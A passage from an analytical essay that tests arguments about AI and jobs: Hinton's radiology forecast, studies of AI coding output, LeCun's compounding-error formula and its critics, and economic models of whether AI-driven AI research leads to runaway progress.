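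The second premise was false, because radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. This seems to explain only part of Hinton's mistake, though people often treat it as the whole explanation. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need only 64 radiologists for every 100 they have now. Keeping all 100 busy would take about 56% more scans, assuming that the rest of the work grows in step with scans. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have kept about 80 busy. So radiologists kept their jobs largely because AI has not taken over the reading.

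Law and money partly explain that, which counts against the third premise. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers are wary because faulty software could harm many patients at once. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes a claim by Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" today. If Katz is right, radiologists could lose work fairly quickly after a change in the rules.

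The fourth premise also failed, though not only because of AI. Cheaper imaging probably encouraged doctors to order more scans, but Americans also grew older and more of them had health insurance.

Hinton has revised his claim more than once. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A claim about direction with no date is almost impossible to refute. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said he underestimated the time by a factor of about three, which can be checked because it would put the change in roughly 2031.

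In a June interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton named two of the missing premises. He said demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes cheaper. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist and did nothing but read scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

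In the same interview he predicted that AI will replace all call centre workers, because demand for complaints calls "is not so elastic". This argument is better than the one from 2016 because it states the premise about demand. But he gave no evidence for that premise, and the interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple queries say their staff now spend longer on each remaining call.

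Gans thinks that if radiology is thriving despite being so obviously exposed to AI, we should be more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere. But radiologists haven't yet faced software that can do all their reading, and the payment rules give them protection that few other workers have. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed makes a similar argument about accountants. They kept their jobs after spreadsheets arrived by moving from routine calculation into advice, but the columnist could reply that spreadsheets, unlike AI, couldn't give advice.

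### More code, not much more software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so software offers the best evidence on the later steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that programmers submit for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

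Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI didn't necessarily cause all of it. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change in the same month among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and then kept growing with use.

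The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two other methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. But they also describe their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. The gain in its older code was small and could have been due to chance.

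The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load, because the company's pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse changes more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, but many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal.

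*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measures stages of work closer to the customer. It matches more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows how activity changed after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

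| Measure | After adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but raised releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of them.

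Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, and more code can't easily make up for a shortage of that work. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't make up for missing human work at all. A simplified version with one stage of AI work (A) and one of human work (H), equally weighted, shows how strong the limit is:

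Output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%.

This result holds only while people keep doing the later stages at the same speed. The company that He and colleagues studied was already handing much of its reviewing to software. A forecaster who assumes releases will always lag this far behind code is extending a pattern without asking what causes it, as the columnist did with exam scores.

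The study also relies mainly on public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use. The low use of new apps could mean that the apps are poor or that customers haven't found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two.

### When the statistics show nothing

The lack of a visible effect on national productivity doesn't show that AI won't have one, though some people argue that it does. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow noticed that productivity figures were similarly sluggish despite heavy spending on computers. Computers did eventually raise productivity, but, as He and colleagues recount, only after a delay and where companies also reorganised work and trained their staff.

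The argument from silence needs at least three premises: that a large effect would have appeared by now, that the statistics could detect it, and that future AI will be no more useful than today's. The experience of the company with the doubling target casts doubt on the first premise. Even with unlimited budgets, the company took ten months to reach the target, which measured only the number of pull requests.

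The second premise can be false because a large gain in a small part of the economy adds little to national output. Suppose programmers produce 2% of a country's output and AI raises their output by 30% over three years. National output would rise by 0.6%, or about 0.2% a year, which would be easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality. If an accounting firm uses AI to give better advice for the same fee, its measured output may not change.

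The example of computers doesn't prove that AI's gains are coming, however, because technologies that fail to transform work don't show up in the statistics either. If eight in ten technologies that eventually transform work show no gains at this stage, and all the failures show none, then someone who began with a 50% chance of transformation should lower it slightly, to 44%.

A forecaster who says AI's effects on work will be delayed should also say for how long. Otherwise, disappointing figures could never count against her forecast. The columnist could predict that accounting firms will bill fewer hours per client by 2028 and employ fewer accountants by 2032. If hours haven't fallen by 2028, she will have less reason to expect the fall in employment.

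## When does an argument that AI cannot do something hold?

To show that something is impossible, a person has to rule out every way of doing it, including ways nobody has thought of yet, while a single method is enough to show that it is possible. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of perpetual motion machines. The law of conservation of energy rules out all of them, so an engineer can reject a new design without studying the drawings. They also quote a Boeing engineer who declared that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. Even if he was right about the engines and materials of his day, there was no reason that every later engine would have the same limits.

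A sentence such as "AI can't do an accountant's job" can make any of three claims:

- Impossible in principle: no machine of any kind could ever do the job. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem was of this kind.
- Impossible for this design: language models, say, can't do the job however much their makers improve them, though some other machine might.
- Not yet done: no existing system does the job.

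If today's best software fails at an accountant's work, that shows that software can't do the work yet. It is weaker evidence that the software's underlying design can't do it, because next year's version may succeed, and it is almost no evidence that machines in general can't.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made a well-known argument about a design. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose one token (a word or part of a word), add it to the text so far, and use the longer text to choose the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called such models "doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, he argued, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

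P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A thousand tokens is about 750 words, so a model with a 1% error rate would almost never write a two-page letter without a mistake. LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the same lecture he said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, so anyone who cites him as an authority for the claim that AI is impossible has misread him.

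The slide gives no value for e, and without one the formula doesn't rule out an answer of any particular length. For any e above zero, the probability approaches zero as n grows, but useful answers have finite length. The table shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth allows answers ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same algebra to argue for optimism in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test could therefore matter a great deal in long tasks.

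### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the premises it needs:

1. Every token has the same chance of being wrong.
2. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one token doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely.
3. The model never recovers from an error.

LeCun's Harvard slide omits the assumption that errors are independent. But in an interview that same month, he called it "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his slides for a later talk included the words "assuming independence of errors". He was open about this assumption but kept using "doomed" for a conclusion that depends on it.

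A defender could replace the first two premises with the weaker premise that the next token always has at least a probability e of being wrong, however well the answer has gone so far. The chance that an answer of n tokens has no errors is then at most (1 − e)ⁿ, whether or not the errors are independent.

Even this weaker premise may be false, because some questions are harder than others. Imagine a model that makes no mistakes on nine questions out of ten but gets 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token answers have no errors, compared with 37% under LeCun's formula. A model that has written 50 correct tokens is probably answering an easy question, so its next token is very unlikely to be wrong.

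Fridman asked LeCun whether the truth might pull a model back toward correct answers, since true statements are presumably common in its training data. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are so varied that some will always make it produce nonsense. That is a reason to expect high error rates on unusual questions, but it doesn't show that errors accumulate within an answer. It fits the imaginary model above better than it fits the formula.

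### If the model can recover

The third premise makes the biggest difference. Suppose that at each step a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. In the long run as many answers go wrong at each step as recover. If p is the share on track, then

0.01 × p = 0.10 × (1 − p), so p = 0.10/0.11, or about 91%

The share is about 91% after both 100 and 1,000 steps, but it would settle at about 9% if the chance of recovery were 0.1%. For long answers, the share therefore depends heavily on the chance of recovery and hardly at all on length, and we can't work out that chance by algebra.

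LeCun's formula gives the chance that every token is right, while the two-state model gives the chance that the system is on track when it stops. Even when recovery is possible, the chance of never making a mistake in 1,000 steps is still 0.004%. For a sum worked out on scrap paper, only the final state matters. But if an AI accountant has already sent a client the wrong tax bill, getting the next one right doesn't undo the mistake.

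Miranda proposes comparing the two models with data on how often systems succeed at outputs of different lengths. The systems would use a checker such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, so they could go back and try again after a failed step. The post doesn't report any results. A defender of LeCun could reply that adding a checker is the major redesign he asked for. If so, his conclusion applies only to models that write straight through without a checker, so few companies would need to abandon language models.

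Experiments show that models can recover from some errors without an outside checker. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model they tested corrected some of them, including models not advertised as able to do this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a newer model, which was much better at adapting to its mistakes and less likely to repeat an action that hadn't worked.

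Recovery is far from reliable, though. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which models reliably fixed errors when told that someone else had made them, but missed the same errors in their own writing. The paper mainly contributes a mathematical theory of why this happens. None of this work gives a general recovery rate for the two-state model, and the rate probably varies a lot between tasks.

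### Evidence that errors build up

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

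To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no mistakes, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more mistakes they inserted, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. The premise of a constant error rate was therefore false for these models. Their error rate rose as the task went on, which made long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies.

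Models trained to reason in writing before they answer largely escaped the effect. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in one go, whereas R1, the reasoning model built from it, could do more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are still autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. LeCun had predicted in the podcast that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models, but on this task, different training greatly improved models with the old blueprint.

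Most work is much less tidy than adding up numbers, however, and mistakes in a real project can be harder to notice. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which an AI agent makes a small mistake early, such as omitting a filter from a database search, and then treats the result as correct. The finished work can be internally consistent but wrong. As the task grows, agents increasingly patch individual problems when they should recheck their assumptions.

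It is also easy to write a formula in which errors get steadily worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives one in which each earlier error raises the chance of another. If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by 5% per step, it reaches about 11% by step 50. I chose those numbers for illustration because the paper doesn't fit the formula to data and describes it as a qualitative approximation.

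### What METR's results can show

People sometimes cite METR's time horizons as evidence for compounding errors, because AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its 50% time horizon would then be like a radioactive half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long. METR had found 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones, so the fit is only rough. As tasks get longer, success falls faster at first than a constant rate predicts, then more slowly.

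Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either, for the same reason that an average error rate of 1% can mislead. If some tasks are much harder than others, early failures are mostly on hard tasks, so the overall risk appears to decline even when the risk within each task is constant or rising.

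Running the same task several times helps show whether agents fail through bad luck at random steps or because the task is too hard for them. In the first case, they should pass some runs and fail others. In the second, they should fail every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends on the task considerably more than it would if agents just had a random chance of failing at each step.

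Zhao's own reanalysis suggests that for five leading models in METR's older data, the risk of failure rose as they worked through a task. This result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could also appear because human working time only loosely measures how hard a task is for AI. METR's curve therefore can't prove that errors compound or that they don't.

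### Do only a few tokens matter?

A more ambitious reply to LeCun replaces his single error rate with two. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are "key tokens", whose correctness depends on distant parts of the text. A key token might be the word "not" in a contract, while most of the words around it follow from grammar and context. If there are k key tokens, the formula becomes

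P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are never wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 40%. With a 1% chance of error on all 1,000 tokens, as in LeCun's figure, it is 0.004%. The improvement is partly because the answer now contains far fewer errors on average, 0.9 instead of 10. If the average were still 10 and every error fell on a key token, each key token would have an 11% chance of being wrong, and the chance of a correct answer would be about 0.0025%, which is below LeCun's figure.

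The reply also holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If it grows in proportion, the decay is still exponential: a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens, and the chance in the first version of the example falls to about 0.01%. If it grows only with the square root of the length, the same answer has about 285 key tokens and the chance is 6%. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this slower growth as a hypothesis. Elsewhere they describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable". If that share stays stable as answers get longer, key tokens increase in proportion to length.

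The 5% to 10% range comes from measurements in earlier studies, but the rest of the model is an interpretation of them. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one test.

The sequel, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), is closer to LeCun's view about unusual questions. If a system must handle every possible task, and new tasks keep producing new kinds of failure that need their own remedies, no finite list of remedies will cover them all. In a restricted job, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction, the same failures may recur often enough for engineers to fix most of them. The paper also concedes that long tasks remain hard when the number of difficult decisions grows with their length.

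As evidence that failures repeat, the paper cites a study in which two error types, AssertionError and NameError, accounted for 86% of failures on a programming test. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test used Python, which typically raises an AssertionError when a program's answer fails a check, whatever caused the wrong answer. One label can therefore cover hundreds of different mistakes. The paper calls its claim about how slowly new kinds of failure appear an "empirical postulate" and says the measurements needed to test it are missing.

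### LeCun's other reasons

LeCun also doubts language models for reasons that don't depend on (1 − e)ⁿ. He told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires four abilities that these models lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering things over time, reasoning and planning. He also said that a model uses the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. This is a real constraint, but the total grows with the number of tokens, as he noted. A reasoning model can therefore use more computation on a hard problem by writing more before it answers.

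LeCun's argument about data compares a model's training text with what a child sees. The text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 million bytes a second, the child's optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, or about 50 times as much as the text. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information for a model to learn how the world works.

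The missing premise is that bytes are a good measure of useful information. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. LeCun's own approach partly supports this objection, because it discards details that a system can't predict, such as the texture of a carpet, and those details take up many of the bytes in a video. His better reply is that people rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can work out enough of this knowledge from text, or from the images and video that developers can also give them.

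Some of the limits that LeCun attributed to the design of autoregressive models turned out to be things the models hadn't done yet. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, maths and using tools among the things they are not good for. In a debate reported by The Decoder, his opponent pointed out that current models can solve Maths Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. LeCun replied that they still lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality.

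LeCun was still making that case in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said almost no AI agents could predict the results of their actions, and dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He thought that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Someone who rejects his formula still has to answer these arguments. The claim about actions is the most testable. Researchers could ask agents to predict what will happen before they act, in situations unlike their training, and count how often the predictions are right.

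### A true theorem that rules out very little

Bruce Edmonds's argument against universal intelligence has nearly the opposite weakness to LeCun's, because the mathematics behind it is sound. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

A program is given the symbols 1, 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next one is 0 or 1. A program that predicts the pattern will continue is right if the full sequence is 1111, and one that predicts it will break is right if the sequence is 1110. If both sequences count equally, neither program is better. The same is true for every other beginning, so over all possible sequences, learning from the past is no better than ignoring it.

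The theorems meet the burden of proof that the Boeing engineer couldn't, because they cover every method, including ones nobody has invented. But their conclusion is about an average over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. An accounting firm's problems do have patterns, because the same clients file similar returns each year under similar rules. The theorems apply equally to people, who can still do accounts. Anyone who infers a limit on AI's usefulness from Edmonds's result has to assume that real problems are spread evenly over all conceivable ones, which is plainly false.

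### Stating a limit that can hold

A defensible claim that AI cannot do something names the system, the resources it has and the task. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a limit that applies to every generative model, given fixed information: no model, however large, can be more reliable than its input allows. For example, a program might have to decide from a client's restaurant receipt whether the meal is tax-deductible, which it is only if it was for business. If half of such meals are for business and nothing on the receipt indicates which ones, no program can classify more than half of the receipts correctly on average, and neither can a human accountant. If the program also has the client's diary, the limit rises, perhaps to nearly 100%. Majumdar likewise treats search, tools and other sources of added context as ways to raise the limit.

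Claims that a particular system can't do something usually rest on tests. DeepSeek-V3, for example, failed the running-total task without written reasoning. R1's success doesn't contradict that result, because R1 is a different system and had room to reason. A sceptic answering the columnist could similarly claim that a named model, given a firm's ledger and receipts but no human help, can't produce a month's accounts free of serious errors in more than half of its attempts. Anyone with the model and some old accounts could check this, and a later model's success wouldn't contradict it, because the claim covers only the named model.

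## If AI speeds up AI research, must progress run away?

Software that could do an accountant's job might also be able to do the job of the researchers who improve it. Many people expect AI progress to run away once that happens. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Today's version of the argument, written out in full, goes like this:

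1. AI systems come to do AI research.
2. Better systems do it better.
3. (Usually unstated) Each gain makes possible a next gain that is at least as large.
4. (Usually unstated) Nothing else that the research needs holds it back.
5. So AI progress runs away.

Good's passage supplies only the first two premises, and both could be true without progress running away. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total increase never exceeds about 21%. If each generation were instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that began the series.

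Chalmers calls the third premise the "proportionality thesis". He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the best place for an opponent to attack. A journal later printed more than two dozen commentaries on his paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, also treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence as the key issue.

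Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This supports the second premise better than the third, because it suggests that more able designers achieve much more, but not that the next discovery will be as easy as the last. Chalmers also points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

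### Can AI improve faster than ideas get harder to find?

Economists have a standard way to state the third premise as mathematics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how efficiently it uses computing power, so that doubling S halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Let R be research effort. Then

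growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling effort only doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, growth slows.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

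growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Say λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, software that has become ten times as good improves about 1.6 times as fast as it did at the start, even though ideas have become harder to find. The *AI 2027* forecasters called this kind of curve superexponential. If β is 0.8, the software improves at only 63% of its original rate.

Sceptics often argue only that ideas get harder to find. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, for example, conclude that this is probably happening in AI research, according to Noahpinion's blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. These findings show that β is above zero. They make an explosion less likely, but a sceptic still has to argue that β is greater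 than λ, because AI, unlike crops, can help do the research that improves it.

People who expect an explosion often leave out λ. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research estimates that the people behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. If a company had a million times as many researchers and nothing else changed, progress would be 1,000 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, but only four times as fast with a λ of 0.1.

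The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the returns to running many agents in parallel diminish very quickly. In the experiments he examines, extra agents help solve many problems sooner but help much less with solving harder ones. He admits that there are fewer such experiments than he would like, and his projection to a billion agents extrapolates far beyond them.

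### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but past growth gives an estimate of their ratio. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of ideas. In that case λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of S, and

λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so software efficiency triples. They think research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1, which is the boundary between accelerating and slowing down.

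But research effort may not rise in proportion to improvements in software, although the simple model assumes it does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by the gain in an AI system's capabilities from better software and the gain in research effort from greater capabilities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of all three is above 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score, and estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain its acceleration, each extra point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

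Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up, which works out at about 9% per point. To reach the threshold at which the feedback sustains acceleration by itself, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to do this, though it seems to be getting stronger.

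That conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
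| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimates differ partly because the first two cover only pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, while the last two cover the whole process of building a model. If the last estimate is right, the threshold is 7% per point, and the 9% from Anthropic's survey would already be above it.

But 9% is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity, and research also needs computing power, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. According to one estimate they cite, salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making labour four times as productive raises total effort by about 59%, or 3% per point. That is below every threshold in the table. At a ratio of 1, the feedback would have to be about five times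 as strong to reach the threshold.

Naam reached a similar result with his own model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), finding that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects extremely rapid progress, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

All these calculations also average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's authors describe their estimates as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

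### The part of the work that AI doesn't speed up

The fourth premise is false if research depends on something that AI can't speed up. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine, and the same formula works for research. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the research goes only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

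The limit is even lower if a prediction is based on the share of code that AI writes, because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly. AI then removes 32% of research time (0.4 × 0.8), so research can go at most about 1.5 times as fast.

A good reply is that people change what they do when part of it takes less time. Consider two research projects that would each have taken 100 hours, one with 40 hours of coding and the other with 90. If AI does all the coding instantly, the first takes 60 hours and the second takes 10. A laboratory that used to do the first kind of project can switch to the second and finish ten times as fast. Applying Amdahl's law to the old mix of work gives a speed-up of only 1.7 times. AI may also learn to do more of the remaining tasks, which raises p.

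The reply works as long as the laboratory has worthwhile projects of the second kind. Cunningham and colleagues explain why these might run out. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Once they have cut that process's computation to almost nothing, the total has halved, and further work on it achieves practically nothing. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. In either case, AI research could speed up dramatically for a while and then slow down.

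Experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If testing a new idea takes weeks on thousands of chips, a faster researcher mostly spends longer waiting. If she can learn as much from smaller tests or more careful thought, the limit matters less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power in this way, but their results were inconclusive. A simple way to learn more would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

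Better AI could ease this bottleneck by earning revenue that pays for more chips. But that loop depends on factories and power stations, so it is slower than one made only of software. People can also interrupt it, as when local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers allowed for this by arguing only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He thought the most likely defeater was that people, or the AI systems themselves, would not want to continue.

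### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to both of the usually unstated premises. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks hold back the parts of a process that could go faster, and that rapid growth runs into physical limits. Measured performance has tended to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He thinks that proponents of an intelligence explosion need very strong evidence, because such an event would be so extraordinary, and that Chalmers and others have not supplied it.

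Chalmers accepts that physical limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is near them. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently stopped just short of the maximum. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is physically impossible, but a weaker one to Thorstad, because each step towards a distant limit can still take longer than the last.

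Chalmers also concedes that his argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, software that triples in efficiency every year adds about the same number of points every year, so the same progress is exponential when measured by efficiency and roughly linear when measured by the index. Thorstad's comparison between performance and computing power has the same problem, because slow growth in a test score may still mean a large change in what a system can do.

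The objections are strongest against the claim that an explosion is certain or highly likely. They don't show that β is greater than λ for AI research, which may differ from the industries economists usually study.

Even if AI progress does run away, it might do so only in some abilities. Chalmers separates the ability that improves itself from the abilities people care about, and says runaway improvement in programming needn't bring an equal improvement in, say, making peace. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. A columnist who goes from "AI is improving itself" to "AI will soon replace accountants" must therefore also assume that the improvement will spread to accounting.

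### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies published several measurements in 2026 that bear on the first two premises. Most of those in the table appear in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The first measurement in the table comes from an index Anthropic published in September.

| What it measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
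| Productivity, by workers' own estimates | About 4 times at Anthropic; 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers whom METR surveyed |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
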